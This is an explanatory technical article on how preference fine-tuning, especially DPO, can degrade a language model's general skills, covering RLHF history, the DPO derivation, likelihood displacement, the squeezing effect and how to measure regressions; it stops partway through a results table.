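# Preventing Loss of General Skills When Fine-Tuning Language Models on Preferences

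## What preference fine-tuning is and what it can cost

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers give the model pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) to make the better kind of response more likely. They do this to make a model more helpful, change its tone, teach it to refuse dangerous requests, or fit it to a field such as law or medicine. The same adjustment can weaken skills the developers didn't mean to change. A model may become more polite but worse at arithmetic, translation or keeping to a required output format.

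### From raw text to preferences

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Most of its abilities come from this stage, including grammar, factual knowledge, several languages, programming and some reasoning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this text comes from people with very different aims and levels of skill. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes, but its own code should resemble the rarer good code in its training data. A model should also know about a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject.

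Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the range of a model's responses by training it to reproduce good responses that people or another model wrote for a set of prompts. Some papers call this instruction fine-tuning. Every prompt needs a good written answer, and people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one themselves.

A preference pair records such a judgement as a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In an example from OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for developers, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen response forecasts morning cloud and then sun, with a high of 68°F (20°C) and a low of 57°F (14°C). The rejected response says in one sentence that it is not particularly cold. The developer prefers the first because it gives figures, though neither response is rude or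 obviously false. But the chosen response is also longer, and the pair doesn't show which difference matters. Training on many such pairs could therefore teach the model to give figures, to write at length, or both.

Before 2023, the usual way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, higher for responses the contractors would prefer. Finally, the language model, which this literature calls the policy, generated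 responses to some 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting away from the supervised model made the policy less likely to exploit errors in the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model, a reinforcement learning loop or new responses generated during training. The developer trains the model on a fixed set of preference pairs with a classification-style loss. This loss is computed from the probabilities that the model and a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, assign to the responses. DPO's simplicity helped it spread. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, observed that developers of nearly all the newest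 open models on public leaderboards had used either DPO or a method that fine-tunes a model on the best of several sampled responses.

### Skills lost and skills hidden

A capability regression is a decline in a skill the model had before fine-tuning. Much of the literature calls this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since the late 1980s, and they usually detect it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

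A lower benchmark score can mean that a model has lost a skill, or that it still has the skill but no longer shows it by default. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that separates these possibilities. A model learned one task and then trained on another. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old task dropped from nearly 100% to around 10%. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on half of the old task's data and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not supply the knowledge needed for the test half, so the model should have scored close to zero if it had lost that knowledge and close to 100% if it had kept it. The scores recovered, and the researchers concluded that the knowledge had survived. This controlled experiment shows that accuracy can fall sharply while the knowledge remains, but not how often this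 happens in large models in use.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes that measuring accuracy at a single point in training does not show whether knowledge has disappeared or is only hidden. The distinction matters for repair because a different prompt or a short round of retraining may bring back a hidden skill, whereas a developer has to teach a lost one again. It matters little to a user who asks an ordinary question and gets a bad answer.

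*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts both as forgetting. It tests what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions such as a required format. For example, after an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained further on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. A team that checked only the first two scores would have missed this loss. Preference training is not always the cause of such losses, since across seven models supervised fine-tuning caused the most drift, while DPO caused less and sometimes restored part of what supervised fine-tuning had removed.

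### The alignment tax

Researchers call a regression caused by training on human preferences an alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The original meaning was broad. The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, defines it as any extra cost of building an aligned system, from no loss of performance to a total loss. Early evidence was encouraging. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest interventions such as prompting did not harm the performance of large models.

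InstructGPT gave the term a narrower, measurable meaning. Ouyang and colleagues found that scores fell after RLHF on four public benchmarks in particular. SQuAD and DROP both contain questions about a passage of text, but DROP's questions require steps such as counting or comparing numbers. HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description, and the fourth benchmark was French-to-English translation. The table gives results for the largest model (175 billion parameters) when the prompt included a few worked examples. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and BLEU does something similar for translations.

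| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, version 2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the remedy, which the team called PPO-ptx. During reinforcement learning they also kept training the model on text drawn at random from GPT-3's original pretraining data. In full, the training maximised

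$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log\pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and π is the probability that a model assigns to a text. The β term penalizes the policy for drifting from the supervised model. The γ term rewards it for continuing to predict pretraining text well. The team used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode (one prompt and one response) and set γ to 27.8.

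Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler fix on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, strengthening the drift penalty by raising β to 100 times its default value. The reward dropped significantly, and the benchmark scores still did not recover fully. A likely reason is that the formula applies the penalty only to responses to the training prompts, which were over 96% English and came mostly from OpenAI's customers. If those prompts rarely ask for French translation, the penalty does not directly constrain how the model does it. The pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

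Even with the remedy, scores on translation and DROP stayed below GPT-3's, as did the score on SQuAD when the prompt contained no worked examples (59.9 against 64.3). When the team trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Giving the pretraining text more weight lowered the reward, although the contractors' ratings of the responses hardly changed.

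The DROP results also appear to show a hidden skill. Without worked examples, the 175-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8, against 27.5 for GPT-3. With four worked passages in the prompt, it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, so it could evidently still do the task. It may have stopped giving the short answers that score well on F1, though Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation. The model trained with RLHF without pretraining text still scored more than seven points below GPT-3 when given worked examples.

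GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its exact losses are now mainly of historical interest, but data mixing for preference training still follows the same idea as PPO-ptx. PPO-ptx applied replay to RLHF. Replay is an older technique from research on forgetting that includes data for earlier skills while training on something new. Teams now commonly mix in general instructions or general preference pairs instead of pretraining data, partly because developers often do not publish their pretraining data, as Lin and colleagues note. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), for instance, uses a variant of DPO to update a model's factual knowledge, and general preference pairs make up half of the training data. The average over six general benchmarks changed by much less than the measurement error during that stage. The experiments did not isolate the effect of the general pairs, so it is unknown how much they contributed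 to this stability.

### The practical problem and who faces it

A team that fine-tunes a model on preferences has to improve a chosen behaviour by a target amount while keeping losses in other skills within a set limit. For example, a company might want its assistant's new answers to win 60% of comparisons against the current version, and accept a loss of at most one percentage point each in mathematics, coding and French. Without the limit, the team would have no reason to stop training while the preferred behaviour was still improving. The team also needs the target, because the safest way to avoid losses is to leave the model unchanged.

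A model's general skills often decline as its reward rises. When Lin and colleagues tracked a three-billion-parameter model through RLHF, its reward rose while its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and declined later, so a team that tested only that skill early in the run would have seen a benefit. The basic remedies they compared all reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. These models were small by present standards, and the tradeoff may differ for larger ones.

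Laboratories that build models from scratch have an advantage here because they hold the original pretraining data and can replay it. A firm that adapts someone else's model usually cannot. Thede and colleagues, several of whom work at the information company Thomson Reuters, studied this situation with models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The original developers had already instruction-tuned all of these models. A firm that fine-tunes such a model risks damaging abilities that it did not create and may have no training data for.

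Some firms have instead used a fine-tuning service. OpenAI's version accepts preference pairs and has a setting called beta, between 0 and 2, where a higher value keeps the model closer to its previous behaviour. OpenAI checks each finished model against 13 safety categories, such as hate and self-harm, but none covers mathematics, coding or translation, so customers have to test for lost skills themselves. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Those who want to continue will need another provider or an open model that they can train themselves. If they train their own, they will be responsible for choosing the data and training settings and for finding regressions.

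## How direct preference optimisation changes a model, and why other skills can suffer

DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the probabilities of a preferred response and a rejected one. Its loss is derived from the same objective as RLHF. The derivation shows why a developer doesn't need a separate reward model, and how little of the model's behaviour the loss controls directly.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

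Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that RLHF maximises, without the pretraining term of PPO-ptx:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

As in the PPO-ptx formula, r(x,y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that response, and beta (β) sets how strongly the formula penalises drift from the reference model. D is the training set, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives the response. 𝔼 is an average over the prompts and over responses that the model in training generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far the model has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's responses, and it is zero only when the two models assign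 the same probabilities.

This problem has an exact solution. Multiplying the objective by −1/β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$$

Now define a new distribution, π*, which reweights the reference model's responses by their reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

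Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then becomes the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the minimum is where the divergence is zero and π equals π*. The best model is therefore the reference model with its high-reward responses made more likely and its low-reward responses less likely. If one response earns 0.5 more reward than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 148 when beta is 0.1, but by only 2.7 when beta is 0.5.

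Nobody can calculate π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But the equation also works in the other direction and gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The remaining step links rewards to human judgements. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ as

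$$p(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward difference of 1.8 gives 86%. The probability depends only on the difference, so when we substitute the expression for the reward into this formula, the term with Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses. The resulting formula contains only probabilities that a computer can calculate in one pass over each response.

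DPO then replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its weights. It looks for the weights under which the recorded judgements are most probable. This amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big],\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

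where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one and m is the reward margin, not yet multiplied by beta. The margin measures how much further training has raised the chosen response than the rejected one. In effect, β log(π_θ/π_ref) has taken over the job of the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation is equivalent to RLHF only under conditions that real training does not meet exactly: people's judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model, the language model can represent any distribution over responses, and the data are sufficient to identify the reward. Even then, the derivation gives the optimal policy only for the prompts in D.

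### What one update does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each training step moves the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g^+-g^-)\big]$$

Here g⁺ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, and g⁻ is the same for the rejected response. Training steps go against the gradient of the loss, so the bracket on the right pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor σ(−βm) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly each pair counts. It is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly and shrinks as the model learns them. When β is 0.1, a pair with a margin of −18 gets a weight of 0.86, a margin of zero gives 0.5, and a margin of 18 gives 0.14. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the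 model's text degenerate.

"Wrongly" here means wrongly relative to the reference model. Training normally starts with the model identical to the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. DPO therefore updates the model even on pairs where the model already gives the chosen response a much higher probability than the rejected one.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −100 and the rejected response −110. These are natural logarithms summed over all the tokens in a response, so large negative numbers are normal. After some training, the values are −102 and −130. Beta is 0.1.

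| | Reference model | After training | Change | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −100 | −102 | −2 | 0.135 |
| Rejected response | −110 | −130 | −20 | 0.000000002 |

The margin is −2 − (−20) = 18, and multiplying it by beta gives 1.8. The loss for this pair has fallen from −log σ(0) = 0.693 at the start to −log σ(1.8) = 0.153, which looks like clear progress on a chart of the training loss, even though the chosen response is only about one seventh as probable as it was before.

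Other outcomes would have given exactly the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. The chosen response could have risen to −82 while the rejected one stayed at −110, which is probably what the developer wanted. Or the chosen response could have fallen to −130 and the rejected one to −158, which would leave the chosen response about one ten-trillionth as probable as at the start.

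With a beta of 0.5, the pair in this example would have reached the same loss at a margin of 3.6. At a margin of 18, its weight would have been about 0.0001, so the pair would have almost stopped changing the model. This is why a higher beta usually keeps a model closer to the reference. But when a pair's margin is negative, a higher beta makes its push on the model stronger, as Ren and Sutherland (2024) point out in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

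### Likelihood displacement

At first sight it is odd that the chosen response can become less likely at all, since the gradient contains a term that raises it. The reason is that both terms act on the same weights. A small step on a single pair moves the weights by a multiple of g⁺ − g⁻. To a first approximation, with the same positive factor c in both lines, this changes the margin and the chosen log-probability by

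$$\Delta m\approx c\,\|g^+-g^-\|^2$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx c\,\big(\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\big)$$

The change in the margin cannot be negative, but the chosen response can still become less probable if g⁺ and g⁻ point in similar directions and g⁻ is long enough. Two answers that share most of their content are likely to have similar gradients. When they do, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

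In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this fall "likelihood displacement". Probabilities add up to one, so if the chosen response becomes less likely and the rejected one does not become more likely, other responses must. The team calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

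Their central experiment used a very simple setup. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered with a single token to say whether it agreed. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, the researchers trained the model with DPO on one random prompt and one pair of tokens. They repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

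| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

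The rows where the model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" show no harm, since most of the listed gains went to other spellings of "Yes". But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", which has a similar meaning, made "Yes" more likely. Razin and colleagues trace this to the vector that the model stores for each token and compares with its internal state to predict the next one. Training moves that state towards the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, and the remaining direction can lie closer to "Yes" than to "No". Earlier work had attributed the effect to long responses, many training examples or limited model capacity. The first two cannot be necessary causes, because it occurred with one prompt and one token per response.

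A larger experiment showed the same thing in a realistic setting. The researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. The model generated two responses to each request, a second model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal made the other less likely too, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result, because no pair rewarded a helpful answer for its own sake. When the researchers trained on a more varied set of responses labelled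 by people, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop.

So displacement depends on the pairs, and it is not an inevitable result of DPO. Razin and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair using the model's internal representations and then trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The chosen responses fell most in the groups with the most similar pairs and rose in the groups with the least similar ones. This sits awkwardly with an argument that *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a thesis, reports from earlier work, according to which DPO must always lower the chosen response. The argument relies on an identity:

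$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]\le 0$$

Once the trained model differs from the reference model, responses sampled from the reference model must lose log-probability on average. This need not hold for chosen responses, because they are selected rather than sampled at random and often come from another source.

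How long the probability of chosen responses keeps falling also varies. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) tracked chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass over the data. The probability kept falling through the fourth pass for 99.6% of these responses in one setting and 35.6% in another.

Displacement matters for general skills because a task such as arithmetic has few correct answers. If a correct solution loses probability, most of the responses that could gain it are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this connection and lists four earlier papers that found DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning. The explanation is plausible, but the list alone does not establish that displacement was the cause. However, Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved instruction following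 and benchmark scores, which suggests that much displacement in ordinary use is benign. They also say it is hard to describe in general which responses gain probability, so they tested refusals, where good and bad outcomes are easy to tell apart.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland offer a partial answer to the question of where the probability goes. Their account starts from the way a language model picks a token. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a training step lowers the log-probability of a rejected token by changing the scores directly, with step size η, the new probabilities are proportional to

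$$p_i\,e^{\eta p_i}\ \text{ for every other token } i,\qquad p_-\,e^{-\eta(1-p_-)}\ \text{ for the rejected token}$$

where p is the probability before the step. A token with a high probability gets a large boost, and a token with a low probability gets almost none. Suppose that four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, that the last one is the rejected token, and that η is 1. After the step, the values are about 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The rejected token gave up less than one percentage point, but the leading token gained ten. Nearly all of its gain came from the two tokens in the middle, which no one had marked as bad.

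Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In their analysis, it is stronger when the model is already confident in one token, which is common after pretraining, and when the rejected token was already unlikely. Both conditions often hold when people or another model wrote the pairs, because the model being trained would rarely have written the rejected text itself.

To test this, the researchers trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 0.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also prepared other responses, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers, and they measured the probability of each response at regular intervals. All of these responses became less likely during DPO. The rejected responses fell faster than their rephrasings and the chosen ones fell more slowly than theirs, so the margin between chosen and rejected responses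 kept growing, as intended. The researchers also took the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the chosen response and added these up. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. During supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the chosen response had risen more slowly, from −130 to −90.

The experiment shows that the model became much more confident in the tokens it already favoured. Those tokens do not necessarily form a good or even coherent answer, because each is measured separately, at one position in a text the model did not write. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this increased confidence could explain why preference-trained models sometimes repeat the same phrases. It could also harm a skill if the right continuation was the model's second or third choice and the model needed sampling or a hint in the prompt to find it, but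 the experiment did not measure such skills.

A further test supports the proposed cause. The researchers first gave the model supervised fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected text was no longer unlikely when DPO began. The squeezing was then weaker. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of the normally trained model in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. Both judges had slightly favoured the normal model before DPO, though the gap between their figures makes the size of the benefit uncertain. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same concentration in Pythia-410M, and an especially steep fall in responses that were already unlikely. This confirmation is useful but narrow, because Pythia-410M is the smallest model that Ren and Sutherland had used.

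Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object that the squeezing account describes a single step that only makes text less likely, whereas DPO also makes text more likely and takes thousands of steps. They took the answers that a model gave at the end of DPO and estimated, at each earlier stage of training, whether the upward or the downward part of the update was moving the model towards those answers. On prompts like those in the training data, the upward part accounted for most of the movement in Pythia-2.8B, and the downward part had no clear effect. On related prompts from another dataset, the downward part moved the model away from its final answers at first and towards them later. There is therefore good evidence that squeezing describes what happens to the probabilities, but weaker evidence that it explains how a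 model behaves at the end of training.

Reducing squeezing and reducing displacement also seem to require different kinds of pairs. The model itself generates both responses in an on-policy pair, so the rejected one is less likely to be improbable, and Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing as a result. But two responses from one model may also resemble each other closely, which could make displacement worse. On-policy pairs did not protect the model in the refusal experiment.

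### How an update reaches other prompts

Displacement and squeezing both concern responses to the training prompts, but a loss of French or arithmetic shows up on prompts that may not resemble the preference data. Training can affect these prompts too because a language model's skills share weights, so changing the weights for one purpose also changes the calculation for others.

The approximation used above for the chosen response also covers this case. Let y′ be a correct answer to some unrelated prompt x′, and let g′ be the gradient of its log-probability. One step on a preference pair changes it by

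$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx c\,g'\!\cdot(g^+-g^-)$$

If g′ is at right angles to the update, the probability of the unrelated answer barely changes. The answer becomes more likely if the two point the same way and less likely if they point in opposite directions. Each step has a tiny effect, but effects in the same direction add up over the many steps of a run. Ren and Sutherland derive a more detailed version that separates three factors: the push from the loss, the similarity of the two inputs as the model represents them, and the model's current predictions. They first demonstrate it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Because 4s and 9s look alike, training on one raised the network's estimate for the other.

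They found a similar spillover in language models during supervised fine-tuning. As training went on, a model became more likely to answer one question with the response to a different question in the training set, though no example had paired the two. In DPO, the preferred and rejected responses both cause spillover, with opposite signs.

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, also treat forgetting as a disturbance of existing weights rather than a shortage of room for new knowledge. This account can explain why DPO sometimes improves skills as well as why it harms them, but whether a given skill will improve or suffer is hard to predict. A developer can calculate g′ for a set of test questions and, when choosing the data mixture, consider whether the updates from preference data and general data conflict.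 But the gradients change as the model changes, so a calculation made at the start becomes less and less informative about later steps.

### Why the reference model gives only partial protection

DPO does not protect every skill the reference model has, even though it is derived from the RLHF objective, which penalises moving away from that model. The reason can be seen in the DPO loss.

For each pair, the reference model supplies two log-probabilities, and only their difference affects training. In the worked example this is −100 − (−110) = 10. A developer could calculate that one number per pair before training, save it and delete the reference model, and the training would run as before. A second reference model that cannot translate French but gives the same number for every pair would produce the same loss for any given weights of the model being trained. The loss therefore doesn't depend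 on how the reference model translates, unless the pairs include translation. The model can translate French at the start because it begins as a copy of the reference model, but nothing in the loss would pull it back if that ability drifted. Some later losses, such as SimPO, leave out the reference model.

RLHF with PPO has a somewhat stronger safeguard than DPO. Its penalty covers responses that the model generates during training, so if probability shifts from "No" to "Yes" on a training prompt, "Yes" starts to appear in the samples and the penalty rises. DPO evaluates only the two responses in each training pair, so a third response can gain any amount of probability unchecked. Neither method checks prompts outside its training set, which probably also limited the drift penalty in InstructGPT.

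Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, make the dependence on the data explicit. Assuming that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, they show that the model with the lowest possible loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\Big(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

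With beta at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024 over a response that is equally common in both. For a response that appears in neither group, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the data do not determine how its probability should change. In practice, nearly every long response appears only once, in one group. The ratio is then zero or infinite, and the loss can keep falling as long as the model keeps pushing the rejected response towards zero probability. The shrinking weight on each pair slows this process but never stops it. IPO, an alternative to DPO, was designed to bound the margin for this reason.

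Pan and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised model where each response has its own adjustable value, a gradient step leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response is absent from the data. In a real network, DPO can still damage behaviour outside the pairs, because responses share weights and the probabilities of all responses to a given prompt sum to one. The theorem is still useful because it shows that an absent response receives no signal of its own, so any change to it is a side effect.

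An experiment with one small model shows how uneven the side effects can be. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 synthetic preference pairs about company filings and tested it on three tasks. One task, router, required the model to reply with one of five fixed labels, and no preference pair covered it. Router accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, averaged over eight runs. It fell even though the probability of the chosen responses barely changed, apparently because Yuan had added a retention term, an extra loss that keeps those responses probable. More than 96% of the margin between chosen and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less probable.

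But a second task without any pairs, which asked for three facts from a filing in a set format, lost only 0.55 points. Most of the chosen responses in the training data were about 200 words long, and Yuan suggests that the router's bare labels were furthest from that style. At least half of the fact-extraction questions also shared companies and document sections with the training pairs, which may have helped. Three tasks and one model are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Yuan also did not run a comparison without the retention term, so it is unclear whether the loss came from the downward push on rejected text, the extra training on long answers or something else.

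## Measuring a model's skills before and after training

The DPO loss is computed only on the preference pairs, so it does not show whether a model's French or arithmetic has worsened. A team has to test such skills separately, before and after training, and decide beforehand how large a drop it will accept.

### Setting up the comparison

The comparison starts with a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. In DPO this is usually the reference model, so the team already has it. If supervised fine-tuning comes first, the team should also keep a copy from before that stage so it can tell which stage caused a loss.

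The team then chooses two groups of tests. Target tests measure the behaviour that the training should improve, and retention tests measure the skills that it should preserve. Retention tests should include the narrow tasks that users depend on, since losses can be very uneven. In Yuan's study of company filings, scores fell by about 30 points on one task and by less than one point on another. The team also needs separate questions for choosing the training settings and for the final check, because if it tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best retention score, that score is partly due to luck.

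A single test of the target skill is rarely enough. Thede and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B with DPO on medical preferences. In blind comparisons of answers to medical questions, GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's 81.1% of the time. But the trained model's accuracy in classifying causal claims in biomedical texts was 44.7% lower than the original's.

Both models must get the same prompts, scoring and decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token from its probabilities. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored one model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A strict filter can therefore make a model seem worse at arithmetic when preference training has only changed how it phrases its final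 answer.

A model can answer the same prompt differently under identical settings, even at a temperature of zero, where it should always pick the most probable token. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that rounding errors vary with the hardware, the software and even the other requests in the same batch, and that these errors can change the response. They cite earlier work in which such differences shifted the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. A team can estimate this noise by testing the starting model twice.

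The same training recipe can produce different models because some details, such as the order of the examples, are random and depend on a number called the seed. A team therefore needs several runs with different seeds to claim that a recipe preserves skills, though one run is enough to judge whether a particular finished model is fit for use. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of language model design, compared two seeds for each of two designs. For one design, the two runs differed significantly in loss even though only the seed had changed.

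### Forgetting, target gain and what an average hides

Kim and colleagues summarise the result of preference training with two numbers, forgetting (F) and target gain (R):

$$F=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[c_k(\pi_{\text{ref}})-c_k(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad R=A(\pi_\theta)-A(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here c_k is a model's score on the k-th of K general benchmarks, so F is the mean score before training minus the mean score after it. A positive F means the model got worse on average. A is the share of held-out preference pairs for which the model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one.

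Calculating R takes little compute because the model does not have to generate any text, but this also means that R does not show whether the model's own answers have improved. Long responses also tend to get lower log-probabilities, whatever their quality. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked 45.3% of the harmlessness pairs correctly, below the 50% expected by chance. A team should therefore also compare answers that the models generate.

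The larger problem is that F is an average. The table shows what happened when Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on a full set of human preferences about helpfulness.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 73.49 | 73.02 | −0.47 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 76.37 | 70.38 | −5.99 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 89.51 | 89.51 | 0.00 |
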